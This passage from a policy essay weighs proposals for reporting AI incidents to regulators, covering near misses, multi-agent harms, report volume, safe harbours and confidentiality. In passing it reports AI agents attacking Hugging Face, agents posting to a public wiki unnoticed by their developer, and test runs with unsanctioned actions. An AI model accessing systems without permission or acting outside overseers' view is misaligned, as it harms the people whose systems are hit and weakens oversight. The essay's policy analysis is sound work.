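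GovAI's policy brief would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it. Either proposal would have covered the Hugging Face and wiki incidents.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) identifies a different gap. The draft guidance on high-risk systems assumes that one system causes one incident. In the paper's example, pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market raised prices by reacting to each other, without explicit coordination. The paper argues that the guidance should cover interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many small events. The same concern applies to systemic-risk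 models, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did little individually.

One objection to a near-miss rule is that it would produce too many reports. The UK's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. If the rule covered every such run, a developer with 10,000 similar runs would have about 820 incidents to report. Each report would also take work to prepare. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, called the Commission's draft template for high-risk systems extensive and the deadlines short. An office of 125 people that received hundreds of long reports from each developer would read few of them properly, and could miss another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

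This is a good argument against requiring full reports on every near miss, but a weak one against telling the regulator at all. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies send a simple notice while they are still containing the event, a thorough report afterwards, and periodic reports on less urgent matters. Companies could combine and anonymise minor cases. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, argues for incident reports that regulators in several countries can accept, so that a company wouldn't have to describe the same breach in several formats.

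A wider duty may also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since every finding creates work and legal exposure. Four people told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen OpenAI's internal investigation of agent activity. OpenAI called the claims about its legal team false, but the incentive exists whoever is right. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. It is reasonable to spare a company a penalty for what it volunteers, but it should remain responsible to the people its agents harmed.

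The other main objection concerns confidentiality, since an incident report may describe an unrepaired security flaw or reveal how a company trains its models. Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need clear assurances, but they criticise state laws that stop agencies from sharing what they learn about internal use, since the federal government is better placed to act on a threat to national security. The AI Act already allows the Commission to share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to discover incidents. Outside researchers were able to find the wiki only because the agents had written on public pages.

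These interests conflict less if the law sets different disclosure rules for each recipient. A regulator can receive a confidential notice within days, the victim can receive the technical details it needs to secure its systems, and the public can receive a summary after the flaw is fixed. Evidence that an agent accessed systems without permission is enough for all of these disclosures, even without proof of loss of control.

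Even under the broadest trigger, no one can report an incident until someone notices it. A 72-hour deadline would have made no difference to the wiki in May, when the agents were already posting but apparently nobody at OpenAI had connected them to the site. In such cases, GovAI's proposals on preserving data and tracing agents would probably help more than a shorter deadline.
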